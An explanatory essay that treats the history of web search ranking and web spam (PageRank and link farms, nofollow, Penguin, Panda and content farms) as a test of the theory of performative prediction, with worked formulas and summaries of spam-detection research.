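# Search ranking and web spam as a test of theories about systems that reshape their own training data

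## How does a search engine change the data it learns from?

A web search engine answers a query with a list of web pages, ordered so that the ones most likely to help come first. It bases the order on the words on the pages, the links between them and visitors' clicks. Publishers, meaning anyone who produces web pages, know this, and many change their pages to rank higher. The engine's operators then have to rank a web that their earlier rankings helped to shape, and they use that web to adjust or train the next version of the ranker. Researchers in machine learning call a prediction performative when it changes the data it is later judged on. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, date the field to 2020. The field's central results concern whether a model repeatedly retrained on such data ever settles. Researchers can check these results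 against more than two decades of experience with web search.

### Crawling, indexing and ranking

Google divides the work of its engine into crawling, indexing and serving. No central register of web pages exists, so a crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, finds new pages by following links from those it has already visited. Site owners can submit a list of their pages to speed this up, and they can also bar the crawler. The crawler returns sooner to pages that change often. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, it may visit the front page of a breaking-news site every few minutes, while a static page can go a month between visits. Indexing means analysing the text, images and tags of a page and storing the result in a large database, the index. To serve results for a query, the engine finds the matching pages in the index and puts them in order, a step called ranking.

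A search engine ranks pages using signals, which are measurable properties of a page or its visitors that serve as evidence of quality or relevance. Harvey's *How search works* gives keywords, titles, links and headings as examples. Google uses over a hundred "raw" signals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes that became an exhibit in the antitrust litigation over Google's search business. A companion exhibit, the department's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), names the three fundamental signals: anchors (links from one page to another), body (the terms in the document) and clicks (how long a user stayed on a page before going back to the results). Together these give a score for how well a page fits the query. A separate quality score, which is mostly the same for every query, represents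 how trustworthy the site is.

According to the Nayak notes, Google builds each signal so that its effect on ranking is monotonic, meaning that an increase in the signal always pushes ranking in the same direction. A publisher who finds any way to raise a favourable signal can therefore expect to rank higher.

Sites can make money from a high place in these rankings because it brings visitors, who buy things or look at advertisements. Google does not sell the places. The clearest example is the content farm, a site that produces articles in bulk to match popular searches. Kim recalled farms that paid students 50 cents an article for thousands of articles on each topic. At that price, a page that brings in one dollar of advertising over its lifetime earns twice what the article cost, whether or not anyone learned anything from it. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push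 down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) counted eHow, a large how-to site, among the content farms.

Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the changing of pages or links to rank higher, whether or not readers benefit, though they often do. In *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012), Google approves of publishers who make their sites faster or replace industry jargon with the words people search for. Web spam is pages or links made to gain a higher rank than their value to readers would earn, and the same post gives keyword stuffing and link-trading schemes as examples. There is no clear boundary between SEO that helps readers and spam. Adding a phrase that searchers use helps them the first time, but by the twentieth it is spam, and no particular repetition marks the change. Google conceded that some of the sites it was about to demote "might not be easily recognizable as spamming without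 deep analysis or expertise".

### Once round the loop

Content farms show the full loop between a ranker and the web it learns from. Google's ranker judged a page partly by how many other pages linked to it and how well its words matched the query. Publishers responded by building large sites full of pages written for the ranker, and these pages became a sizable part of the web that Google crawled. In about 2008, according to Kim, Google started a team to work on page quality. Google's best-known ranking update (a change to the ranking system through new rules, new weights or a retrained model), called Panda, followed on 24 February 2011. According to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), Panda noticeably changed the results for 11.8% of queries in the United States, lowering the rank of sites that copied from others or offered little.

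A week before Panda, Google released a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. Panda didn't use these blocks, so Google could check the update against them, and it reported that Panda dealt with 84% of the several dozen most-blocked domains. In April, Google began using data on blocked sites in the ranking itself in some high-confidence cases (Google, 2011). This was sensible, but agreement between the blocks and the ranking would from then on have been weaker evidence that the ranking was good, because the blocks now helped to produce it. The ranking also influenced the blocks, since people can only block sites that a ranker has shown them.

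Publishers were meanwhile studying Panda. Google complained in *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (May 2011) that some had "fixated" on it, and said it had released over a dozen further adjustments since. It offered publishers 23 questions to ask themselves, such as whether they would give the site their credit card number, but kept the signals secret so that nobody could game them.

Publishers' responses to a search engine's ranking can be benign. When people began searching on phones, Google told developers that it would rank pages built for small screens highly in those searches. This gave developers a reason to build such pages, which helped anyone with a phone. Some changes in the data also have causes other than the ranker; people would have bought phones anyway. The theory of performative prediction isolates the part of the change that the model causes, but that part is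 seldom easy to separate from the rest in a real engine's records.

### Amplification, manipulation and withdrawal

A signal can lose its value as evidence in three quite different ways once a ranker relies on it.

In amplification, displaying a result prominently produces more of the signal used to rank it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click. Google had the same problem with an early signal that compared how often a link was shown with how often users clicked it. Nayak explained that for a query such as "currency conversion", the first link may be reasonable but no better than the second, yet it gets more clicks because it is first. A ranker that treated those clicks as evidence of quality would confirm its own order,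 even if nobody cheated. An engineer fixed the signal by adjusting for position.

Manipulation occurs when publishers fake the signal. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys books after learning that a model predicts a student's success partly from the number of books at home. The survey cites Goodhart's law here, the economists' saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. On the web, somebody might register a domain name containing "best-places-to-eat-lunch" in the hope that the name alone will raise the site's ranking. This example comes from a Google guide, which describes a system built to discount such names.

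Honest people also change the data, less visibly, when they stop supplying it. Once cold callers start using a telephone directory, subscribers remove their numbers, and those who remain are no longer typical. Similarly, when a site owner bars the crawler, the search engine loses the words and links on those pages.

Retraining the ranker on fresh data helps more with manipulation than with amplification or withdrawal. If manipulation has weakened a signal, retraining can lower that signal's weight, provided that honest judgements of quality are available to train against. Retraining tends not to reveal amplification, because the fresh data agree with the ranker better than the old data did. It can do little about withdrawal, since no choice of weights brings back evidence that people have stopped providing.

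### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, put the loop into mathematical form. Write θ for the numbers that fix a model; for a ranker, these would be the weights on its signals. The distribution map is the rule D(θ) that says what data appear once the model with parameters θ is in use:

Z ~ D(θ)

where Z is one observation, consisting of some features and an outcome. The map has no memory. The same model brings forth the same data whenever it goes into use, which is a strong thing to assume of a web full of pages written for last year's ranker. Write ℓ(Z; θ) for the loss, the penalty for the model's error on Z, and E for the average.

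A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces:

θₛ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] when Z ~ D(θₛ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error once everyone has reacted to it:

θₒ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] when Z ~ D(θ)

The formulas differ only in the last bracket. Stability compares models on fixed data, while optimality lets the data change with each candidate model. Retraining (formally, repeated risk minimisation) means fitting a model again on data produced while the previous model was in use. It leaves a stable model unchanged, but it can fail to reach the optimum.

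A biased coin, an example from Perdomo and colleagues, illustrates the difference. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, while the real probability is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the connection between feature and outcome apart from the prediction's influence, and ε is how strongly the prediction shifts the outcome in the predicted direction. Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, and let error be the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

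An ordinary fit, on data that no model has influenced, gives θ = μ = 0.100. Once that model is in use, the coin changes: when X is +1, heads comes up with probability 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.625, but the model predicts 0.600. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the true probability, so each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. The successive values 0.100, 0.125, 0.131 approach the stable point μ/(1−ε) = 0.133, and the remaining distance shrinks to a quarter at each step. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges this way whenever the data respond weakly enough to the model, given a suitable loss.

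The optimum lies elsewhere, at μ/(1−2ε) = 0.200.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = +1 | Actual chance once the model is in use | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by five percentage points, yet it has the lowest error because its exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Retraining it once lowers θ to 0.150, on the way back to 0.133. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between lowering error by learning what the world is like and lowering it by steering the world towards something more predictable. Retraining is designed to do only the first. They also compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.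 Anyone can test whether a model is stable by collecting data and refitting it, but data from a model in use do not generally show how another model would have performed.

The coin example is a small model of amplification when ε is positive. Setting ε to −0.25 makes it a crude model of manipulation, in which the feature becomes less useful as the model gives it more weight. With retraining, the weight falls from 0.100 to 0.075, rises to 0.081, and settles at 0.080, while the optimum is 0.067. A ranker that allowed for manipulation in advance would give the signal less weight than the weight that best fits its data. The coin example doesn't model withdrawal, because its feature is never missing.

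### From hand-set weights to trained rankers

In the coin example a formula does the retraining, but for much of the history of search, people did it. Google's traditional ranking followed the style of Okapi BM25, a standard formula for scoring how well a document's words match a query, and engineers added signals and set their weights. "Retraining" in those years meant that engineers looked at results, disliked some of them and revised the weights. Google expected to make roughly 500 improvements to search in 2011, and its list of changes for March 2012 has 50 items, a few of them cosmetic. According to one item, engineers had switched off a classifier for the text of links because other methods worked better.

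Microsoft switched to trained rankers earlier. *RankNet*, a Microsoft Research retrospective by Chris Burges, dates the effort to 2004. RankNet was a neural network that took a list of numbers describing how well a page matched a query and returned a single score. It learned from pairs of pages, adjusting itself slightly each time so that the page human experts had judged more relevant scored higher. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) tested it on data from a commercial search engine in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, and Search Engine Journal's *MSN Search Updates Results Based on RankNet* reported that Microsoft's public engine had started using it. It replaced an earlier trained ranker, a linear one that took several days to train on a cluster of machines. In *Beyond PageRank*, Richardson, Prakash and Brill soon used RankNet to combine properties of pages with data on how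 often people visited them, and outperformed PageRank, Google's original link-based score.

The experts' scores are outside labels, meaning judgements of quality that do not come from the ranking loop. Publishers could alter RankNet's inputs, but they could not directly change the judgements it was trained to match. A ranker that learns from clicks does not have outside labels, because its own past rankings influenced what people clicked.

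It is less clear whether Panda learned from data. Google's 2011 announcements describe it only as algorithms that assess site quality, without specifying whether engineers trained them on examples or wrote them by hand, though Panda is commonly called a classifier, a program trained to sort good sites from bad. The first clear date for machine learning in Google's search ranking is 2015. Clark (2015), in *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines*, reported that RankBrain, which turns words into lists of numbers to guess the meaning of unfamiliar queries, had gone into use across Google search early that year and had become the third most important signal. Google scientist Greg Corrado told Clark that the other signals came from human insight, "but there's no learning". Google's *How AI powers great search results* calls RankBrain the first deep learning system in its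 search engine and dates the next ones to 2018 (neural matching, which relates whole queries to whole pages) and 2019 (BERT, a language model sensitive to word order and small words). Abril (2019), in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here’s How*, reports that Google announced BERT's use in search on 25 October.

If Kim is right, Corrado's "no learning" was too strong. Kim also called almost every signal except RankBrain and its successor DeepRank hand-crafted, but said that Google produces most of them by running a regression on page content, clicks and raters' scores, which statisticians would call learning. These signals are hand-crafted in the sense that an engineer can read the resulting curve, move a threshold and know what will happen. Kim said Google prefers this because engineers know what to fix when something breaks. Google was resisting proposals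 to share its data with rivals at the time, so its engineers had good reason to emphasize their own work, but Corrado had said much the same ten years earlier, outside court.

So for most of this history, θ stands for a mixture of fitted curves and human decisions, and a ranking update only roughly resembles the minimisation in the formulas. Some components resemble it much more closely. Google periodically fed RankBrain new data. Navboost is a table of which pages users clicked for which queries over the most recent 13 months. Engineers trained RankEmbed, a newer neural signal, on a sample from a single month of searches. In each of those months, an earlier version of the ranking had chosen what users saw.

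## What happened to links once they counted as votes?

By the late 1990s, publishers had already made much of the wording on web pages unreliable as evidence. In 1998, Brin and Page reported in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that people abused any text that visitors could not see, and that numerous companies specialized in manipulating search engines. The paper describes Google as a prototype at Stanford University with an index of 24 million pages. The prototype relied heavily on links from other pages and the wording of those links, which a publisher could not simply type into the page being ranked.

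Brin and Page called their link-based score PageRank and defined it like this:

PR(A) = (1 − c) + c × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T. The damping factor c (Brin and Page write d) is usually 0.85. Each page divides 85% of its own score equally among the pages it links to, and every page receives another 0.15 even if no page links to it. A link from a page with a score of 20 and ten outgoing links therefore adds 0.85 × 2 = 1.7. On this scale the average page scores 1, provided every page links somewhere. (Brin and Page state that the scores sum to one, which would require dividing the first term by the number of pages.) Because each score depends on others, a computer starts from a guess and recalculates until the scores stop changing. Brin and Page needed a few hours on a workstation to do this for 26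 million pages. They also explained that someone who clicks links at random, and occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page, will visit pages in proportion to their PageRank.

Links were good evidence in 1998 because people made them for readers. An author had to find a page and think it worth a visit. Brin and Page argued that Yahoo's home page, for example, would be unlikely to link to a poor or broken page. They also noted that existing search engines had made little use of the link graph, so hardly anyone had a reason to add a link to raise a page's rank. In terms of the coin example, they were measuring μ, the connection between feature and outcome before any model had acted on it.

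Brin and Page wrote that anyone could publish anything on the web, and that because search engines directed so much traffic, manipulation for profit had become a serious problem. They designed the ranking so that no single factor could have too much influence, and they made the credit for repeated words taper off quickly. PageRank has no such taper. They were most confident about a variant that gives the 0.15 a page receives regardless of its links to only one page or a chosen group of pages. They thought this could make it "nearly impossible" to mislead the system deliberately. The standard version gives the 0.15 to every page, even when one person has made thousands of them.

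### The arithmetic of a link farm

A link farm is a set of pages that one owner controls and uses to raise the score of a target page. Suppose k pages each link only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Write t for the target's score and b for the score of each of the others:

b = (1 − c) + c·t/k

t = (1 − c) + c·k·b

Putting the first line into the second gives t = (1 − c)(1 + ck) + c²t, and therefore

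t = (ck + 1)/(1 + c)

With c = 0.85 and k = 1,000, the target scores 851/1.85 = 460 times as much as the average page. If it did not link back to the farm, it would score 128 times the average. The links back send 85% of the target's score to the farm, which returns 85% of that to the target, so each unit of score that reaches the target eventually counts 1 + c² + c⁴ + … = 1/(1 − c²) = 3.6 times. Score from links outside the farm is multiplied by the same factor.

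*Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) gives the same formula, divided by the number of pages on the web because it uses the other scale. It also proves that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score, though some do equally well. The farm's 1,001 pages hold 1,001 units of score between them, and the links move 460 of these to the page the owner wants people to see, without creating any more. But each extra page adds another 0.46 to the target's score, with no diminishing returns, and a program can write pages at almost no cost.

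Owners can raise their scores by cooperating. If two owners each have a farm of 1,000 pages, and each target links only to the other target, both scores rise from 460 to 851. In larger groups, the gain depends on how the targets link. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina analyzed ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 pages whose targets link in a ring, and found that the largest farm loses by taking part, since it would do better alone once it had more than 9,091 pages. If every target links to every other, all ten gain. Honest authors had also long used rings to lead readers from one site on a subject to the next, so a search engine could not treat a ring alone as proof of spam.

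Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina believed that spammers already used all these techniques widely. A writer at Search Engine Roundtable stopped reading their paper after two pages because the methods were so familiar (*Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques*, 2005).

The same algebra suggests a way to catch farms. A search engine can compute every page's score twice, the second time giving the free share only to pages known to be good, and look for pages whose score collapses. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina tried this on the AltaVista search engine's index of August 2003. The method picked out 25,000 of 31 million sites, and about 95% of those were targets of very large farms. It therefore wrongly flagged few sites, but the 95% figure doesn't measure how many farms it missed. They also describe a method that looks for groups of pages that reinforce one another's scores, but it could also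 pick out bloggers who often cite each other.

Brin and Page had essentially recommended cutting off the free share, and TrustRank, a later ranking scheme, rests on the same idea. Without the free share, the target's score becomes cλ/(1 − c²), where λ is the score that reaches it through links from outside, so the score no longer depends on k. Even a million of the spammer's own pages then add nothing without a link from a trusted site. Under ordinary PageRank, too, an outside link that carries one average page's score helps the target as much as 1/(1 − c), or nearly seven, extra farm pages.

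It is hard to tell how much of this Google had put into practice by then. In November 2003, a ranking change disrupted many commercial results. Site owners nicknamed it Florida and could not agree whether it had targeted links or wording.

### Links taken from blogs, and links bought

The easiest outside links to get were those a spammer could place without asking. Blogs let visitors leave comments, and a comment could contain a link. The ranker treated a link to a discount pharmacy, left in a comment under someone's holiday photographs, as a recommendation by the blog.

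Google's *Preventing comment spam*, posted on 18 January 2005, announced that blog software would add the attribute rel="nofollow" to every link a visitor could create, and that Google would give those links no credit in ranking. Google stressed that the attribute was not a vote against the blog. Ten makers of blogging and publishing tools, including WordPress and LiveJournal, had signed up by then, along with the rival search engines of Yahoo and MSN, and more than a dozen others joined soon after. Most bloggers would not have to do anything, because a software update would add the attribute for them.

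Bloggers disagreed about whether nofollow would deter spammers. Willison (2005), in *rel=“nofollow”*, was optimistic, but passed on another blogger's prediction. Mark Pilgrim expected spammers to continue anyway in the hope of hitting an undefended site. He was right, and nofollow protected the ranker from spam much better than it protected bloggers. Spammers had little reason to check which blogs used the attribute, because a program that posts comments costs almost nothing to run and even a link without credit can bring a visitor. In the trade publication Search Engine Land, *Nofollow couldn’t save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* quotes Google's own webmaster team on the comments it had received, most of them off-topic or plain spam, and adds that few blogs still allowed comments by then.

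Honest commenters lost their votes as well. If someone answered a question on a blog by linking to the best source, the engine now discarded that link as evidence, and default software settings made this happen on a great many sites at once. This is withdrawal in the sense used earlier, except that the engine's operators had requested it. Some site owners tried to be more selective. A blogger who signs as distler (2005) put nofollow on commenters' own web addresses but left it off links in the body of a comment, and two weeks later exempted anyone who signed a comment cryptographically. According to The Signpost's *Wikipedia ponders joining search engines in fight against spam* (2005), developers quickly built the feature into Wikipedia's software, and volunteers then debated using it on only some links. These compromises were meant to keep the informative links, but they required somebody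 to decide which links were informative, a judgment the engine's operators had hoped to get from the links themselves.

Nofollow did not stop site owners from placing links for money. The best-known case is J.C. Penney, an American department store chain. In February 2011 the New York Times reported that thousands of seemingly unrelated sites linked to Penney's, and *Google Punishes J.C. Penney for Gaming Search* (Boulton, 2011) relays that many of them seemed to contain only links. The store had sold well over the holiday season. The incentive to rank first was clear. An advertising network's study, cited in The Drum's *New York Times exposes JC Penney’s Google search secrets* (2011), found that the first result received 34% of Google's traffic on average, about twice the share of the second.

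At seven o'clock on a Wednesday evening, Penney ranked first in Google's results for "living room furniture", and by nine it ranked 68th. A fall that fast looks more like a deliberate penalty by Google than a routine adjustment of weights. Penney dismissed its search consultants, said it was disappointed, and promised to keep working "to retain our high natural search position". The case suggests that the automatic defences of the time were weak, since a national retailer had ranked first for an ordinary shopping query until a newspaper exposed the scheme.

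### Penguin, from punishing to ignoring

In April 2012 Google launched a ranking update that became known as Penguin. Google announced it as a measure against web spam in general and said it would noticeably change results for about 3.1% of queries in English and 5% in Polish, where spam was heavier. One of the two examples in the announcement was a site whose outgoing links were unrelated to the garbled text around them. By October, Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin Update 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* (2012) concluded that the real impact had been on sites with too many low-quality links pointing to them. In *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today*, Cutts (2013), the Google engineer who had announced the original update, counted the release of 22 May 2013 as the fourth Penguin launch and the first with a new version of the algorithm.

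Penguin made it possible for an incoming link to harm a site, whereas under plain PageRank a link could only help or do nothing, and a site's owner does not control who links to it. Suppose a publisher can buy a set of links for $100, with an even chance that they escape detection and earn $300. If the engine merely ignores the links it catches, the expected return is $150 and the publisher will buy. If it also demotes the publisher's site, causing a $200 loss, the expected return falls to $50 and the purchase is no longer worthwhile. Demotion is therefore the stronger deterrent, but it also gives a competitor who spends the same $100 an even chance of inflicting a $200 loss. A site whose former consultant bought links years ago is in as much danger as one buying them today. Owners therefore had reason to ask other sites to remove links, including harmless ones, and webmasters who received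 these requests had reason to link less in future. Both responses leave the engine with fewer honest links to learn from.

Google also refreshed Penguin's list of affected sites only from time to time, so a site that had cleaned up stayed demoted until the next refresh. Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time* reports that the sites hit in October 2014 waited nearly two years. During that time their rank depended partly on links that some of them may have long since removed. A distribution map with no memory has trouble accounting for this, because the ranker's results depended on its own past state and publishers were responding to that history.

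On 23 September 2016 Google changed both features. Illyes (2016), in *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm*, explained that Penguin would now update its data as Google recrawled each page, and that it "devalues spam" by adjusting ranking on the evidence of spam instead of affecting a whole site. Observers generally describe this as a move from demoting bad links to ignoring them. Under Google's wording an adjustment could still be downward, but the change does reduce the damage that a stray link can do. By the reckoning above, it also makes buying links more worthwhile, unless Google had become much better at recognising them. Faster updates help both honest owners repairing their sites and spammers testing what works. Google added that it would no longer comment on refreshes, so from 2016 outsiders cannot compare the timing of changes in the web's links with that of changes in Penguin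 as they could before.

### Does a high rank attract links?

Link farms, comment spam and bought links are all manipulation, but amplification can also distort links without any dishonesty. People who write web pages search for things to link to, and they find whatever already ranks well. Chakrabarti, Frieze and Vera (2005), in *The influence of search engines on preferential attachment*, argue that this confines page writers' attention to a small set of "celebrity" pages. They call the result a "virtuous circle of limelight", in which a high rank brings links and the links entrench the rank.

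Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, looked for the effect in real data. They downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared the incoming links of the 7.8 million pages present both times. The 20% of pages that started with the most links gained over 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained practically none.

This shows that popular pages attract links, but they would do so on a web without search engines too, since people also find pages by following links. Cho and Roy acknowledge this and point out that nobody can switch the engines off to compare, so they used a model. If people only surf, a page's visits are proportional to its popularity P, the share of users who like it. If people only search, visits depend on rank. Query logs suggested that clicks fall off as rank to the power −3/2, and a crawl of the web suggested that rank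 itself varies as popularity to the power −3/2. Multiplying the exponents gives visits proportional to P^(9/4). A page that 90% of users like then gets 140 times the visits of a page that 10% like, compared with nine times under surfing. The disadvantage is greatest for new pages. In the model, an excellent page that starts out liked by one in a hundred million users becomes popular after about 25 units of time under surfing and 1,650 under searching, 66 times as long.

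Other authors have often repeated that number, or the rounder 60, but it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In Cho and Roy's equation, while a page is still obscure, the wait is proportional to its starting popularity raised to the power −5/4. If the page starts with one admirer in ten million, the wait falls from 1,650 units to about 93, roughly four times the wait under surfing. The model also assumes a single search engine that returns the same pages in the same order every time.

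That last assumption is the one that Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, attacked. They collected the number of incoming links and the share of traffic for 28,164 sites and asked how fast traffic grows with links. In each model traffic varies as the number of links to some power, so the models are easy to compare:

| | Exponent | Extra traffic for a site with ten times the links |
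|---|---|---|
| Surfing only | 1 | 10 times |
| Searching only, with the exponents of Fortunato and colleagues | 1.8 | 63 times |
| Searching only, with the exponents of Cho and Roy | 2.25 | 178 times |
| Observed, over the range where a power law fits | 0.8 | 6 times |

Heavily linked sites received less traffic than they would have even if people had only followed links and never searched. Fortunato and colleagues' explanation is that each query matches only a small part of the web, so a page competes only with the other matches. The top result in a search for a particular accordion's repair manual may be nowhere near the top million pages by PageRank. In their simulations, if each query matches one page in ten thousand, the ten thousand highest-scoring pages on the web all have about the same chance of a click. With a realistic mixture of broad and narrow queries, the model reproduced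 the observed curve over four orders of magnitude.

Their data are imperfect because the traffic figures come from people who had installed one company's browser toolbar, and cover whole sites, while the link counts cover front pages. More importantly, they measured visits at one time, whereas Cho and Roy measured new links over seven months, so both findings could be true. However, a small detail in Cho and Roy's results favours the milder view. Relative to the links they already had, pages in the second-highest fifth gained links faster than those in the top fifth, which one would not expect if the top pages were pulling ahead of all the others. I think search does bring more links to pages that rank well, but the variety of people's queries keeps those pages from monopolising links.

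### The weight of links in 2025

In a February 2025 call, HJ Kim still counted links among three fundamental signals. The signals' initials are A, B and C, so their order doesn't indicate their relative weight. The Justice Department's notes of the call also describe PageRank as a signal of a page's distance from a known good source, and as one input to the quality score. This version of PageRank is much closer to the variant that Brin and Page thought nearly impossible to mislead than to the formula they made standard. By Kim's description, a thousand pages that no trusted site links to have no PageRank to pass on, however their owner links them together.

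## What happened to text once pages were written for the ranker?

A publisher who wants more links needs other pages to supply them, but anyone can change the words on their own page. *Adversarial Web Search*, a survey by Carlos Castillo and Brian Davison, gives the basic formula for weighing a word:

weight = (n/L) × log(N/m)

Here n is the number of times the word appears on the page, L is the page's length in words, N is the number of pages in the collection and m is the number that contain the word. A word counts for more if the page repeats it and if few other pages use it. The engine makes one list of weights for the page and another for the query, and scores the page by how closely the proportions in the two lists match. A page containing only the words "cheap flights" therefore gets the highest possible score for that query.

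Publishers can hardly affect N or m, but they control n and L. Some repeat a term. Others add unrelated words so that a page matches more queries, insert spam phrases into copied text, or combine copied sentences into a page that looks new.

### Machine-made pages

In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (2004), Fetterly, Manasse and Najork looked for pages with statistics that a human author would be unlikely to produce. According to BeSoft Solutions' *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (2011), they judged 61 of 751 sampled pages (8.1%) to be spam in a crawl that began in November 2002, and 37 of 535 (6.9%) in a crawl from the previous summer.

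The three researchers explained their tests in a patent application, *Content evaluation* (2006). If all the pages on a site have nearly the same number of words, a program has probably filled in a template. A single machine that serves thousands of host names is also suspicious, although a site that hosts personal pages may do the same. Links can also show that a program made the pages, if far too many pages have the same number of incoming links. In the application's hypothetical example, 369,457 pages have exactly 1,001 incoming links each, where the overall pattern of the web predicts 2,000 such pages.

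In *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web*, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2005) describe finding one of their largest spammers by luck. While measuring how much web pages change from week to week, they noticed that German pages were about nine times as likely as others to change completely. They traced this to a single operator, who accounted for over a million of the roughly six million German addresses in the crawl. The operator's program assembled each page on request from grammatical German sentences in random order, so the extract in a search result looked normal. If the program had always served the same text at the same address, which needs only a small change, the researchers would have missed the site. Most of their earlier tests would not have flagged it either. They then wrote a test for stitched text, which looks for pages made up largely of five-word phrases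 that also occur on at least four other pages. It picked out the German site and a number of similar ones.

For *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006), Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues manually judged a much larger sample of 17,168 English pages, drawn at random from those that Microsoft's MSN Search had collected in August 2004. They classed 2,364 (13.8%) as spam. This does not show that spam had grown since 2002, because the samples differ in language and in how the crawler chose pages. MSN's crawler also discarded some spam before the researchers saw it.

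The study's best single test for spam was to compress the page. A compression program replaces repeated passages with short references, so a page that repeats its keywords shrinks more than ordinary prose. Of the pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam. But most spam pages are less repetitive than that, and compression alone caught only 27.9% of the spam. Other tests measured the length of the title, the average length of words (to catch run-together terms such as "freemp3") and how likely the page's short word sequences were in English.

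Ntoulas and colleagues combined these tests in decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions that a program learns from labelled examples. They trained ten trees in turn, each giving more weight to the pages that earlier trees had misclassified, and combined their votes. Together the trees caught 2,037 of the spam pages (86.2%) and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate ones (1.3%). The test pages came from the same month as the training pages, so these figures describe the spam of August 2004, before any spammer had reacted to the trees. The researchers expected some decline in accuracy and pointed out, for example, that adding common words to gibberish would defeat one of the tests.

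They also argued that a search engine doesn't have to catch all spam, only enough to make it a worse investment than genuine content. Their own results suggest that this is hard. If an engine removes 86.2% of spam pages, a spammer has to make about seven times as many for the same number to survive. A spammer who pays writers couldn't afford that, but a program can produce seven million pages for little more than the cost of one million.

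### Articles written to order

Content farms paid people to write text that was mostly grammatical and original, so statistical tests for machine-made text had little to detect. The best-known farm was Demand Media, a Californian company founded in 2006 that owned eHow.

Demand used algorithms to choose its subjects. In WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*, the Wired writer Daniel Roth gave an example. An algorithm selected "cake" and "butterfly" because people were searching for the words together, advertisers paid well to appear beside them, and few pages covered the subject. A second algorithm collected longer searches that contained both words. Proofreaders, paid eight cents a headline, turned the result into "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating". A freelancer wrote the article for $15, and a copy editor checked it for $2.50. Roth said that the algorithm's titles were worth five times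 as much as those Demand's editors thought up.

Demand Media estimated what each piece would earn before commissioning it, according to Poynter, an American journalism institute. By the second quarter of 2010, it was publishing over 5,700 articles and videos a day, according to CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*. That is about two million a year.

Nicholas Spangler, a laid-off newspaper reporter, wrote for Demand that summer and described the work in CJR's *In Demand* (2010). On most days Spangler could choose from about 270,000 topics, typically paying $3 to $15 each, and earned $360 for over forty hours of work. The first article, on the medicinal uses of a plant, took three hours. Spangler spoke to no doctors and thought the article might be wrong. For another title, "How to Set Up a Pony Ride with No Ponies", Spangler suggested renting ponies, but the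 editor rejected this because the title ruled ponies out. A second draft, which proposed yaks and camels among other things, also failed. The algorithm had already set the title, and neither the writer nor the editor could conclude that the question had no good answer.

Demand's chief executive, Richard Rosenblatt, defended the business in an interview with the technology writer Om Malik, saying that people wanted the information and that 50,000 of them searched every month for ways to make detergent at home. That defence is reasonable when nobody else has answered the question. Roth thought some of the articles were worthless, some were pretty good and none were great. A pretty good article is better than no article, but it does harm when it ranks above a better one or earns so much of the available advertising money that nobody can afford to write the better one.

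Publishers used link farms to manufacture evidence for pages they already had, whereas with content farms, Google's rankings and advertising prices together determined which pages were written. Google also supplied both visitors and revenue to Demand Media, which owned eHow. It sent eHow 60% of its visitors, and Search Engine Land's *Demand Media's IPO* quotes the company's stock-market filing, in which advertising arrangements with Google accounted for 26% of total revenue in the first half of 2010, up from 18% in 2009.

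### How Panda judged a site

Google responded with an update called Panda. According to *Google tweaks search to punish 'low-quality' sites* (2011), Google had been working on the problem for more than a year and spent several months on the update itself. Google did not explain in its announcements whether Panda had learned from examples, but two of its engineers, Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, told Wired in March 2011 that it had. Google showed sites to outside testers and asked them questions, such as whether they would give their children medicine a site recommended. Engineers then trained a classifier to find measurable properties that separated the sites testers trusted from those they did not. The classifier could score sites that no tester had seen.

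The testers' answers are labels from outside the system, and a publisher can improve them only by persuading strangers. The properties that predict those answers are easier to imitate. Castillo and Davison describe spammers who copy a well-written article and insert their own terms or links, so the page keeps the measurable features of good writing.

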